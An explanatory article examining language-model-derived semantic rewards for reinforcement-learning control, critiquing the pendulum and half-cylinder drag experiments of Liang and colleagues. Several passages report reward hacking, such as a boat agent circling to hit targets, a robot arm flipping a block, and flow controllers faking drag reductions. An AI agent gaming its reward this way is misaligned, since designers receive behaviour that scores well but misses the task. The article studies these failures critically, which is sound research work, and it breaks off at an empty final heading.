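# Language-model-derived semantic rewards in place of hand-engineered reward functions for reinforcement-learning control

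## Stating a control objective in numbers or in words

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts on a system (a robot arm, a car, water flowing past an obstacle) and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Over many attempts it learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Engineers usually write a formula for the reward, and writing and tuning it is called reward engineering. In the 2020s researchers began using language models for part or all of this work. These are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can compare, judge and write sentences. The engineer states the goal in ordinary words, such as "the pendulum is upright and still", and the model helps turn them into a reward.

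### States, actions and returns

The state is the condition of the system at one moment: for a pendulum, its angle and its speed. An action is whatever the agent does next, and a policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, often with some randomness. The reward function takes the state, the action and the state that follows, and gives back one number. In the usual definition, which Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) set out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, the agent's target is the discounted return, a sum over a whole run:

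G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of the same reward now. Because the agent maximises the discounted sum, it will accept low rewards for a while if higher ones follow.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used training algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It alternates between collecting data with the current policy and updating the policy on that data. In each round, it removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20 per cent.

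### A formula for the pendulum

A standard exercise asks the agent to swing a pendulum up from a random position and balance it upright by applying a torque. The Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* page, the documentation for the common software version, gives this reward for each step:

r = −(θ² + 0.1·θ̇² + 0.001·a²)

Here θ is the angle from upright in radians, θ̇ the angular velocity (at most 8 radians per second either way) and a the torque (at most 2 newton metres). The best possible reward is 0, for a pendulum that stands upright and still with no torque, and the worst is −16.27. A run lasts 200 steps.

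The weights 0.1 and 0.001 set the relative importance of the three terms. The penalty per step is 9.87 for hanging straight down, 6.4 for moving at top speed, and 0.004 for full torque. A speed of one radian per second is thus as bad as an angle error of 18 degrees, while torque adds almost nothing to the penalty. If the last weight were ten thousand times larger, the penalty for full torque would be 40 per step, four times that for hanging down, and the agent might do best to leave the pendulum where it is. The engineer has to choose these weights based on which trade-offs are acceptable, because no law of physics determines them.

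The formula also penalises the speed that the task requires. The torque is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build up speed. The penalty is 12.4 when the pendulum passes the lowest point at 5 radians per second, compared with 9.9 when it hangs there motionless. Training still works because swinging up gives a higher return over the whole run.

### Why such formulas are hard to write

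The pendulum is an easy case because everything the engineer cares about is an angle, a speed or a torque. For the harder case of driving, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car among the things a reward should cover. Anything the formula leaves out has no effect on the reward, so an agent rewarded for progress, with no term for comfort, may brake and accelerate hard.

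Weights cause problems even when a reward function has the right terms. Knox and colleagues took nine published driving rewards and compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine formulas gave the crash the higher total. They then calculated the number of crashes per kilometre above which each formula scores not driving higher than driving. None of these rates was lower than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one of the nine formulas came from a racing video game, where real-world safety hardly applies. One argument for lenient penalties is that an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move if each crash is penalised heavily. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy or raise the penalty as the driving improves, and that the final formula should not depend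 on the agent's skill during training.

An engineer could avoid weights by setting the reward to 1 for success and 0 otherwise. But an untrained agent may never succeed by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. So engineers add rewards for behaviour that usually helps, a practice known as reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of 19 driving publications. In one, the reward function penalised lane changes, although a car sometimes needs to change lanes to move away from a pedestrian behaving erratically.

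In practice, designers try a reward formula, watch the agent and adjust. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way, as did 92 per cent of the 24 experts whom Booth and colleagues surveyed. Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts to design a reward for a small grid world in which the agent must drink before it can eat, and the aim is to stay fed. The reward functions of 53 per cent failed to encode the task, meaning that the best policy under them differed markedly from what the expert wanted, and 68 per cent had tuned theirs to one algorithm or its settings. The experts tended to score each state and action separately, while the algorithm adds the scores up. For example, if being hungry but not thirsty earns as much reward as being fed, it is optimal for the agent to stay at the water and keep drinking.

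In the best-known failures, the agent collects the reward without doing the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game whose score came from hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored 20 per cent more than human players on average without finishing the race. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead.

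*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found that more capable agents often earned more of the written reward but less of the true reward than weaker agents did. Benchmark designers have still not solved this problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the rewards for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for human-shaped robots. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned over 75 per cent of the available reward, and the human raters, two of the paper's authors, judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much, which is evidence of the problem that does not depend on the raters.

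One response is to write better formulas. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) start from a verbal description of the task and ask why each aim matters, until "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". They then find a measurable stand-in for each basic aim, drop the redundant ones, and fit the weights to a person's choices between pairs of hypothetical outcomes. This makes the weights much less arbitrary. The method still depends on each aim having a measurable stand-in, and the best they offer for "passenger discomfort" is a satisfaction score.

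### Four uses of a language model

For a semantic reward, the designer states the desired outcome in words, as a goal sentence. A describer, which may be a fixed template, a program or another model, turns the current state into a state description. A language model then computes the reward from how well the description fits the goal. In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that manual reward design is becoming obsolete, and they call the translation from human intent to numbers lossy and error-prone. They concede that words can be ambiguous, since "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping.

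The simplest semantic reward compares two texts. In *LinguaFluid*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use goal sentences such as "The state is at θ=0" and descriptions such as "The state is at θ=0.5". A model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the reward is the similarity of the two lists:

r = cos(φ(g), φ(s))

where g is the goal sentence, s the described state and φ the model. The policy itself never reads either sentence. It sees only the numerical state, and the words reach it through the reward alone.

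A language model can also judge an agent's behaviour directly. *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023) relies on a model's ability to learn a task from its prompt, and uses the model's judgement as the reward. In both this approach and the comparison of embeddings, a language model replaces the hand-engineered formula as the source of the reward during training. The reward is still a number, because PPO requires one.

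A third arrangement adds the language score to an existing reward. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) does this in robot tasks where PPO already receives a hand-made reward. Because that reward can still guide the agent when the language score is misleading, success in this arrangement is weak evidence that stating the objective in words would have been enough.

The fourth use is to have the model write reward code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a procedure in which the model reads a task description, often together with the simulator's source code, and writes a Python function that computes the reward. An agent trains on that function, and the model revises it based on the results. The reward is still a numerical formula, written by the model instead of an engineer, so it can have the same weaknesses as a hand-engineered one. Most of these generated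 functions are weighted sums, and later rounds of revision mainly adjust the weights.

Speed strongly affects which use is practical. Su and colleagues put a single call to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, at one to ten seconds. With one call per step, the calls alone would take at least eleven and a half days in a training run of a million steps. Writing code needs only occasional calls. Comparing embeddings needs a score at every step but can use a far smaller model. Zhang and colleagues report about 5 milliseconds per camera image, or under an hour and a half for a million images.

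### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding model learns to give sentences of similar meaning vectors that point in similar directions. The one that Liang and colleagues use turns any sentence into 768 numbers. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction).

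Suppose embeddings had only three entries, and the goal sentence had the embedding (2, 1, 2). Its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Let state A have the embedding (2, 2, 1) and state B have (−1, 2, 2), both also of length 3. For A, the products of matching entries sum to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and dividing by the product of the two lengths gives a similarity of 8/9, or 0.89. For B, the products sum to −2 + 2 + 4 = 4, and the similarity is 4/9, or 0.44. An agent with this reward would therefore earn more in A than in B. Doubling every entry of A would leave its similarity at 0.89, because similarity depends only on the direction of the embeddings.

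Liang and colleagues argue that such a reward is smooth because two states cannot differ in reward by more than a constant times the distance between their embeddings. That is correct, but the distance is between embeddings of sentences. Control depends on states closer to the goal having sentences closer to the goal sentence, which the bound does not guarantee. For example, the sentence for 0.5 radians may be no closer to the goal sentence than the sentence for 1.2 radians.

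### Measuring agreement with Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ

The physical objective is the measurable quantity that the designer cares about, such as angle error or drag. A semantic reward is monotonic if it always rises as the physical objective improves. To see how close a reward comes to this, researchers rank a set of states twice, once by each measure, and compare the rankings. Liang and colleagues use two standard coefficients. Kendall's τ looks at every pair of states:

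τ = (n_c − n_d) / (½·n(n − 1))

where n is the number of states, n_c the number of pairs that both measures put in the same order, and n_d the number that they put in opposite order. Spearman's ρ uses the difference d between the two ranks of each state:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

This form of ρ assumes that no two states tie. Both coefficients run from −1, for exactly reversed rankings, to 1, for identical ones.

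This example uses five positions of a motionless pendulum with no torque, so the hand-engineered reward is just −θ². The semantic scores are invented.

| Angle error (radians) | Formula reward | Rank | Semantic score | Rank | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 2 | 0.91 | 4 | −2 |
| 1.0 | −1 | 3 | 0.95 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.0 | −4 | 4 | 0.93 | 3 | 1 |
| 3.0 | −9 | 5 | 0.86 | 5 | 0 |

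The two measures disagree on two of the ten pairs formed by the five states, because the semantic score is lower at 0.5 radians than at 1.0 or 2.0. This gives τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The squared rank differences sum to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Comparing the semantic score with the angle error itself, which should fall as the reward rises, would give −0.6 and −0.7. A good semantic reward therefore has coefficients near −1 when compared with a quantity to be minimized, such as drag.

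Neither τ nor ρ shows where the disagreement lies. In the table, the agent loses reward near the goal, as it moves from 1.0 to 0.5 radians. If the same five scores are reordered as 1.00, 0.95, 0.86, 0.93, 0.91, the dip moves to 1.0 radian and the reward rises steadily from there to upright, but τ and ρ are still 0.6 and 0.7.

The size of the differences between scores also has no effect on either coefficient. Scores of 0.9504, 0.9503, 0.9502, 0.9501 and 0.9500 would give a perfect 1 on both, although an agent would gain almost no reward by moving from the worst state to the best. A plateau is a range of states like this, over which the reward hardly changes while the physical objective does.

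## Swinging up a pendulum by matching sentences

Liang and colleagues first tried sentence matching on the standard pendulum task. They kept the simulator and replaced only the reward formula. The pendulum suits a first test because every state has both a semantic reward and a hand-engineered one, so the two can be compared.

### From a state to a reward

At every step the simulator outputs the cosine and sine of the pendulum's angle from upright, and its angular velocity. For a pendulum 1.20 radians (69 degrees) from upright and turning at 4.00 radians per second, these are 0.36, 0.93 and 4.00. The describer, a short program with a fixed template, calculates the angle from the sine and cosine and writes "The state is at θ=1.20, θ̇=4.00." The embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 turns that sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. The agent's reward for the step is the cosine similarity between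 this vector and the vector for the goal sentence.

Because the policy takes only the three numbers as input, the finished controller runs without a language model, but it also cannot follow a new instruction. As Liang and colleagues note, the reward is easy to extend to new goals by changing the instruction, but the agent must then train again on the new scores.

Liang and colleagues used GPT-4o, a large generative model from OpenAI, only before training, to suggest wordings for the goal and the state descriptions. A sentence encoder, which is a much smaller kind of model, does the scoring while the agent learns. It maps a text to a vector and cannot write an answer or reason about a pendulum.

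The encoder's contrastive training also matters. According to its Hugging Face documentation page, *all-mpnet-base-v2*, the developers fed the model batches of sentence pairs, computed the cosine similarity of every possible pairing within a batch, and adjusted the model so that true partners scored higher than the rest. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* puts the training data at more than a billion pairs. This training teaches the model which texts belong together, but it does not directly teach that 0.5 is closer to 0 than 1.2 is. Sentence Transformers rates this encoder highest in quality among its general-purpose models but warns that a high leaderboard rank does not guarantee good results on a particular task.

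### Which goal sentence?

Liang and colleagues don't state exactly which goal sentence they used to train the pendulum agent. They give "The state is at θ=0" as an example in the introduction and "keep the pendulum upright" in the appendix. The state template also varies. The main text uses the sentence quoted above, while the appendix uses a bracketed form, "[angle = θ, theta_dot = θ̇]". An encoder's output depends on the wording, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which combination of goal sentence and template produced the results.

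The choice of goal sentence also affects how much the method relies on language. With "The state is at θ=0", the engineer has already specified the target as a number, so the encoder only has to estimate how far one written number is from another, which subtraction would compute exactly. The goal "keep the pendulum upright" is closer to an objective stated in words, but it requires the encoder to associate "upright" with an angle of zero. That association is a convention of this simulator. Many textbooks measure the angle from the hanging position, so the same state description would refer to a pendulum at the bottom. The template doesn't specify which convention applies.

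### What the template keeps and leaves out

Liang and colleagues explain that they include numbers in the descriptions because words alone would be too ambiguous. They round to two decimal places because more digits would make the embeddings overly sensitive. All states that match to the nearest hundredth therefore get the same sentence and the same reward. One hundredth of a radian is about 0.6 degrees, which is precise enough for balancing a pendulum.

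Rounding also makes the number of possible sentences finite. The angle can take 629 values from −3.14 to 3.14 and the speed 1,601 values from −8.00 to 8.00, which makes about a million sentences, no more than the number of steps in the training run. An engineer could compute the reward for every sentence in advance and see where it dips or goes flat. Liang and colleagues recommend testing descriptions offline, because an agent may explore poorly if the sentences are too alike, and they think such tests take few resources. They do not publish a map of the reward across all the pendulum sentences. To recognise a dip, the tester would still need an independent measure of progress, either the angle error or the hand-engineered reward that the sentences replaced in training.

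The semantic reward also involves a trade-off between angle and speed. For the state at 1.20 radians and 4.00 radians per second, the formula subtracts 1.44 for the angle and 1.60 for the speed, giving a reward of −3.04 before any torque penalty. A motionless pendulum at 1.20 radians would score −1.44, slightly better than the −1.60 for one passing through upright at 4.00 radians per second. Under the semantic reward, the state whose sentence has an embedding closer to the goal's would score higher. The encoder implicitly weights angle against speed, but no engineer chose that weighting, and it could vary across the range.

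The template omits torque. This hardly matters in this task, because the formula's torque penalty totals at most 0.8 over a whole run. For a machine where effort must be kept low, the description would have to include the action as well as the state.

A more awkward gap arises because angles a full turn apart represent the same position. The describer reports angles between −π and π, so a pendulum just to one side of the lowest point is at 3.14 and one just to the other side is at −3.14. The sentences for these almost identical positions differ by a minus sign. The hand-engineered formula squares the angle and gives both −9.86. The encoder has no such symmetry built in, so the reward may jump each time the pendulum swings through the bottom, which it has to do repeatedly to gain height. The reward may also differ between other mirror-image states, such as 0.50 and −0.50. If the encoder scored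 one side higher, the agent would have a reason unrelated to the task to favour that side. A template that gave the sizes of the angle and speed without their signs would remove the problem.

### Two propositions about the reward

Liang and colleagues offer two propositions in support of the method. The first is that some state s* has the highest similarity to the goal:

s* = argmax cos(f(φ(s)), f(g))

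Here φ(s) is the sentence for state s, g is the goal sentence, f is the encoder, and s* is the state with the highest similarity score. Such a state always exists, because any finite list of scores has a largest one, but the designer needs to know which state it is. The paper assumes that the encoder reflects closeness in meaning and that the goal is well defined, and so expects s* to match the intended result, θ = 0 and θ̇ = 0. This reasoning is circular, because assuming that similarity tracks closeness to the goal already implies that the goal state scores highest.

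The proposition holds without that assumption in one case, when the goal sentence is the template filled in with zeros: "The state is at θ=0.00, θ̇=0.00." The upright, motionless pendulum then produces exactly the goal sentence, so the two vectors are identical and their similarity is 1, the highest possible value. This guarantees the reward only at the goal, not at the states on the way there. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a goal like "keep the pendulum upright", which no filled-in template can match word for word.

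The second proposition is the smoothness claim introduced earlier, which limits differences in reward to a constant L times the distance between embeddings. The proof takes one line. Scale all embeddings to length 1, which leaves their cosines unchanged, and write g for the goal's vector and u and v for the vectors of two states. Then

|g·u − g·v| = |g·(u − v)| ≤ ‖u − v‖

so the bound holds with L = 1. But the proof uses nothing about language. A program that gave every sentence a random vector of length 1 would satisfy the same bound with the same constant, and its scores would be useless as a reward.

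The reward would be smooth in the physical state only if nearby states also had nearby embeddings, and the template's rounding rules this out in the strict sense. Angles of 1.2049 and 1.2051 radians differ by only 0.0002, yet the description gives them as 1.20 and 1.21. The reward is therefore constant within each rounding cell and jumps at each edge. Small jumps need not hurt learning, because PPO uses sampled rewards to estimate which actions turned out well and never differentiates the reward function. A reward that increases in the wrong direction is more harmful, and even a perfectly smooth reward can do this. Neither proposition addresses whether the reward increases in the right direction, so the case for the method depends on the experiment.

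### Training and one successful run

The agent trained for a million steps, or 5,000 runs of 200 steps each. PPO used a discount factor of 0.99 and updated the policy after every 2,048 steps, going over each batch ten times. The policy was a neural network with two layers of 64 units.

Sentences from the same template share most of their text, so the cosine similarities used as rewards may all lie in a narrow band well above zero. This offset does not change which policy is best, because each run lasts exactly 200 steps and a constant added to every reward raises every policy's return by the same amount. In a task where a run can end early, the same constant could favor policies that prolong the run or cut it short.

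Liang and colleagues track training with two curves. One is the mean reward per run. The other is the explained variance, which measures how well a second network, the value network, predicts the discounted reward still to come:

EV = 1 − Var(V_target − V_pred) / Var(V_target)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction. Both curves rise and level off, which the paper presents as a sign of improving performance. But both depend only on the semantic reward, so an agent that had settled in another high-scoring position, with the pendulum far from upright, could produce the same curves.

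A run of the trained agent provides better evidence. The pendulum settles near upright at about step 100, with its angle and speed approaching zero. The torque also approaches zero after some early oscillation. Without ever receiving the hand-engineered reward, the agent learned the swing-up, including the phase in which it has to move the pendulum away from the goal to build up speed.

For the same run, Liang and colleagues compared the semantic reward with the hand-engineered one and found τ = 0.74 and ρ = 0.90. If no two states tie, a τ of 0.74 means the two rewards put 87 per cent of all pairs of states in the same order. They also report p-values below 10⁻⁵⁰, but these add little because such p-values assume independent observations, and each state in a run follows closely from the one before.

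The make-up of the run raises the coefficients, so even a reward that only separated balancing from swinging would look fairly good. If the pendulum swung for 100 steps and balanced for 100, such a reward would score every balanced state above every swinging one but order the states within each group at random. Half of all pairs would fall across the two groups and be in the right order, giving expected coefficients of τ = 0.50 and ρ = 0.75. The measured values are higher, so the semantic reward also gets some of the ordering within the groups right. They do not show whether it does so among the near-upright states, where the agent has to make its last corrections, or among the swinging ones.

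All these states also come from an agent that had finished learning. An untrained agent visits different states, mostly in the lower half of the circle, and the reward has to guide it through those states first. A correlation over all million sentences would cover both sets of states.

### Correlations with the opposite sign

Liang and colleagues' summary table lists mean correlations of τ = −0.60 and ρ = −0.84 for the pendulum. Taken literally, these mean that the semantic reward tends to fall as the hand-engineered reward rises, the opposite of what the single run showed. An agent that maximised such a reward should have learned to keep the pendulum away from upright.

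They most likely changed what they compared. If the table compares the semantic reward with a quantity to be minimised, such as the size of the penalty, a negative coefficient is the desired result. The drag task supports this explanation, because there they compare the reward with drag power and the coefficients are negative in both the figure and the table. The results for Burgers' equation, their second task, switch sign between the text and the table, as the pendulum's do. They also describe the table's correlations as "relatively high", which makes sense only if the minus sign is a convention. However, they do not explain the change, and they introduce the two coefficients as measures of agreement between the semantic and the environment reward, so a good result should be positive.

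Even ignoring the sign, the averages are weaker than the example. A τ with an absolute value of 0.60 means that 80 per cent of pairs are in the right order, compared with 87 per cent in the run chosen for the plot.

### A hundred runs against ordinary PPO

For the main comparison, Liang and colleagues trained a second agent with PPO on the hand-engineered reward. They ran each agent 100 times from random starting states and scored both with that same reward. The semantic agent had a mean return of −129 with a standard deviation of 164, and the second agent had a mean of −178 with a standard deviation of 30. Returns closer to zero are better, so the semantic agent did better on average but was far less consistent.

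Results from other sources give context for these numbers. HumanCompatibleAI's *PPO Agent playing Pendulum-v1* and SB3's *PPO Agent playing Pendulum-v1* are pages for two published agents trained on the ordinary reward. OpenAI Gym wiki's *Leaderboard* collects users' results with various algorithms. The leaderboard covers an earlier version of the task, but according to the Farama Foundation, the later version behaves identically.

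| Agent | Mean return | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic reward, Liang and colleagues | −129 | 164 |
| Ordinary reward, Liang and colleagues | −178 | 30 |
| Ordinary reward, HumanCompatibleAI | −189 | 66 |
| Ordinary reward, SB3 | −230 | 143 |
| Best entry, OpenAI Gym wiki | −107 | none given |
| Lowest entry, OpenAI Gym wiki | −152 | 11 |

A mean of −129 is good control, in the middle of the leaderboard's range. The spread, which Liang and colleagues attribute to sensitivity to the starting state, is harder to interpret. No return can exceed zero, so a standard deviation larger than the distance from the mean to zero implies a tail of very bad runs. One run at about −1,760 and 99 at about −113 would produce the reported figures. A pendulum that hangs motionless for the whole run scores −1,974. Ten runs at about −620 and 90 at about −74 would produce the same figures, but −74 is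 well above the best average on the leaderboard. A few near-total failures are therefore more plausible than many mild ones. On a real machine, such failures would matter more than the mean. A count of the runs that ended upright would have shown which pattern occurred.

The baseline agent's standard deviation of 30 is also oddly small. The starting angle can lie anywhere on the circle, so one start in ten is within 18 degrees of upright, and a competent agent should score close to zero from most of these. If a tenth of the runs did so, the others would have to average −198 to give a mean of −178, and the standard deviation would be at least 59. Both published PPO agents have standard deviations above 59. The leaderboard's small spreads are probably standard errors of a mean over 100 runs, which are a tenth of the standard deviation. The baseline's smaller spread suggests that the agent did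 badly even from easy starts, or that its starts varied less than those in the standard task.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the two agents perform almost identically, but the difference of 49 points is about three times its standard error, so luck in the starting states is unlikely to explain it. Luck in training still could, because two agents trained on the same reward can end up with different returns. They report 100 runs of each agent but no repeated training from different random seeds, so their results compare two particular agents and are weaker evidence about the two rewards.

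The ordinary agent's lower return suggests a weakness in how it trained, not that sentences express the task better than the formula does. The table scores both agents by the formula, and only the ordinary agent trained on it. Apart from the effect of discounting, a fully trained agent of that kind could not score lower than one trained on a substitute. The HumanCompatibleAI agent came within 11 points of the ordinary agent with a tenth as many training steps (100,000), a higher learning rate and a discount factor of 0.9.

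Reward scale may be part of the reason. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, while the formula's penalties reach 16 per step and add up to discounted returns in the hundreds. The value network has to learn to predict these returns. Dividing the formula by a constant would bring the two rewards into a similar range without changing the best policy. If the ordinary agent then caught up, the semantic agent's advantage would have come from the size of its rewards rather than the meaning of the sentences.

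## Reducing drag behind a half-cylinder

The pendulum's state is only an angle and a speed, so its describer could report all of it. A flow has a velocity and a pressure at every point, which is far too much for one sentence. In their drag task, Liang and colleagues therefore reduce the flow to one number and describe that number in words. The semantic reward follows the physical objective more closely in this task than in their other two.

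### The flow and the control cylinder

Fluid moving past a blunt body separates from its surface and leaves a wide wake of slow, swirling fluid. The pressure in the wake is lower than at the front of the body, and this difference drags the body downstream. A small spinning cylinder at the edge of the wake can reduce this drag by speeding up the fluid near it, so that the flow partly reattaches to the body and the wake narrows.

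Liang and colleagues simulate a half-cylinder of diameter D with one small control cylinder behind it. The Reynolds number, Re = UD/ν, compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity, where U is the inflow speed and ν the kinematic viscosity. Here it is 500, at which a cylinder normally sheds vortices from alternate sides. The agent has one action, ξ, which sets how fast the control cylinder rotates. The physical objective is the power coefficient:

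C_P = F·U / (ρ·U³·D)

where F is the force on the body along the flow and ρ the fluid's density. Positive values here mean drag and negative values mean thrust. The target is zero, where the body has neither. Despite its name, the coefficient measures force and leaves out the power needed to spin the cylinder. It is half the usual drag coefficient, which Fan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Active Flow Control in Experiments*, define with an extra factor of one half in the denominator.

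Times are given in units of D/U, the time the inflow takes to travel one diameter. The control cylinder stays still for a warm-up of 2 units while the flow develops. The agent then takes 30 steps between 2.1 and 3.6 units, so it controls the flow for only 1.5 units, whereas a full cylinder at this Reynolds number takes about 5 units to shed one pair of vortices. Liang and colleagues chose the short warm-up partly because their computing resources were limited. Fan and colleagues, who simulated a full cylinder with two control cylinders at the same Reynolds number, let the wake develop for 80 units and then controlled it for 50.

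A short run can still show whether spinning the control cylinders helps. *WaterLily.jl* (2024), the paper on the flow solver that Liang and colleagues used, reports that a similar flow settles within a few units when the control cylinders spin at a constant rate. But a run of 3.6 units is weak evidence that the agent could suppress a fully developed wake.

### Six levels of drag

At each step, the describer squares C_P, picks one of six phrases and appends the squared value to two decimal places. The sentence encoder from the pendulum task then scores this text against the goal. The last column below gives the square roots of the thresholds, which are easier to compare with the measured drag.

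| Phrase | C_P² | Size of C_P |
|---|---|---|
| Drag is negligible, well done | below 0.01 | below 0.10 |
| Drag is minimal with slight resistance | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.10 to 0.22 |
| Drag is mild but noticeable | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.22 to 0.32 |
| Drag is moderate and affecting motion | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.32 to 0.45 |
| Drag is strong and significantly slowing flow | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.45 to 0.59 |
| Severe drag condition detected, flow heavily impeded | 0.35 or more | 0.59 or more |

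Squaring removes the sign, so a body with a thrust of 0.3 gets the sentence "Drag is mild but noticeable" even though it has no drag. The reward still suits the task because the target is zero.

Squaring also makes the printed number coarsest near the goal. Every C_P smaller than about 0.07 rounds to a squared value of 0.00, so the describer writes the same sentence for all of them. For C_P between 0.70 and 0.80, a range not much wider, it can print 16 different values.

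### How far the drag fell

Without control, C_P stays around 0.4. With the trained agent, it gradually falls to near zero as the semantic reward rises. The simulated flow supports this result. Behind the uncontrolled body, fluid flows backwards between 2.6 and 5 diameters downstream. When the cylinder spins, the backward flow at 2.6 diameters largely disappears, and the velocity further downstream is closer to the inflow velocity. The agent therefore reduced drag in the way an engineer would want, by narrowing the wake.

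Liang and colleagues also tested the policy from a starting rotation of ξ = 6, which was not used in training. The policy kept the wake slender and produced a slight thrust. Drag at ξ = 6 is already low before the agent acts, so this was an easy test of the generalisation they claim. *WaterLily.jl* finds, in a similar example with a full cylinder and two control cylinders, that ξ ≈ 6.26 gives the most thrust for the power used in spinning. The two papers print different formulas for ξ, so the values may not correspond exactly. Starting with a cylinder spinning the wrong way would have been a harder test.

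The semantic reward and C_P have a Kendall's τ of −0.81 and a Spearman's ρ of −0.95, not far from the ideal value of −1 for drag.

For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained a second agent with PPO on the numerical reward −|C_P| and scored both agents by that formula. The semantic agent scored −38 and the numerical one −35, which they call essentially the same. Thirty steps at the uncontrolled value of 0.4 would add up to only −12, so neither score can be a plain total over one successful run, and they do not explain what else the scores might represent. If both scores use the same scale, the semantic agent did about 9 per cent worse.

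Each score is also a single number with no spread, so luck in training could explain the gap here, as it could for the pendulum. In *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control*, Becktepe, Franz and colleagues (2026) criticise this habit across the field, noting that many studies start every run from the same flow and some report only one training run. Their benchmark, FluidGym, uses five random seeds and ten test runs with separate starting flows.

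### Where the reward goes flat

Liang and colleagues identify four plateaus in the semantic reward as a function of C_P: 0 to 0.05, 0.1 to 0.3, 0.4 to 0.55 and 0.6 to 0.8. These cover three quarters of the range from 0 to 0.8. The plateau near zero does little harm, because an agent that reaches it has almost finished the task. The one from 0.1 to 0.3 matters more, because an agent can cut the drag by two thirds there and gain hardly any reward.

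The six levels explain part of this pattern. The reward changes noticeably in the three gaps between plateaus, and each gap contains or touches a threshold: 0.10, where "negligible" becomes "minimal"; 0.32, where "mild" becomes "moderate"; and 0.59, where "strong" becomes "severe". The other two thresholds, 0.22 ("minimal" to "mild") and 0.45 ("moderate" to "strong"), lie inside plateaus and have little effect on the reward. Presumably the encoder places the phrases in each of these pairs at about the same distance from the goal.

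The levels also do not explain why the lowest plateau ends at 0.05 when its phrase applies up to 0.10. Rounding may be the reason, as the printed value changes from 0.00 to 0.01 at about 0.07. Elsewhere the digits seem to have little effect on the reward, which stays nearly flat between 0.6 and 0.8 even though the describer can print 29 different values after the same phrase in that range.

A rough calculation suggests that the phrases account for most of the correlation. It assumes that the states are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, and that a reward ranks the six levels correctly but orders the states within each level at random. Two randomly chosen states then share a level 18 per cent of the time. Those pairs contribute nothing to τ on average, so the expected τ is −0.82, and a similar calculation gives a ρ of −0.96. The measured values are −0.81 and −0.95. The real states may not be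 spread evenly, but an encoder could produce coefficients of this size just by putting six phrases in order.

The agent learned despite the plateaus, probably because this task is easy. Drag starts at about 0.4, just above a range where the reward rises as drag falls. Spinning the cylinder faster in the right direction then keeps lowering the drag, so random variation in the action can carry the agent across the next plateau. In a task that required several coordinated actions, an agent might stop improving at 0.3.

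### The drag coefficient inside the describer

The main objection to this experiment is that the describer needs the drag as an input. The simulator computes the force on the body, and the describer converts it to C_P² and looks up a phrase. One line of code could compute the reward −|C_P| from the same force. The semantic version adds five thresholds, six phrases, a goal sentence and an encoder, but its output still depends only on C_P. For drag up to 0.8, a table of about 70 numbers, one for each sentence the describer can produce in that range, would give the agent identical rewards.

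Liang and colleagues conclude that their approach removes the need for carefully engineered reward functions, but in the drag task that engineering was done in the template instead. A person, with GPT-4o's help on the wording, decided what to measure, where to put the thresholds and which phrase to attach to each level. An image-based score such as that of Zhang and colleagues avoids part of this objection, because it compares the goal with raw camera images. That works for a visible goal such as an open drawer, but drag is a force and isn't visible in a camera image.

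Fan and colleagues towed a real cylinder with two control cylinders through water. Spinning the control cylinders at full speed lowered the usual drag coefficient from 1.17 to 0.72, a saving of 0.45, but by their friction formula the spinning used power equivalent to about 0.37 in the same units. When they included this power, the best constant speed was about 80 per cent of the maximum. The describer's text in the drag task leaves out the power used for spinning, so the agent isn't rewarded for saving it, however well the encoder captures the meaning of "drag".

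A numerical reward can fail in the same way. In *Drag reduction or reward hacking?*, Cavallazzi, Pérez-Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026) studied turbulent flow along a wall, using a reward based on the pressure gradient that drives the flow. Two flawed controllers achieved large apparent drag reductions but increased the total energy lost in the flow, because they pumped power in through the wall. Counting the true wall power in the reward and making other corrections to the controller gave a saving of 17 per cent. A verbal description of the flow as "low drag" would not have exposed the problem unless the describer had also measured the wall power.

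### Words against weights

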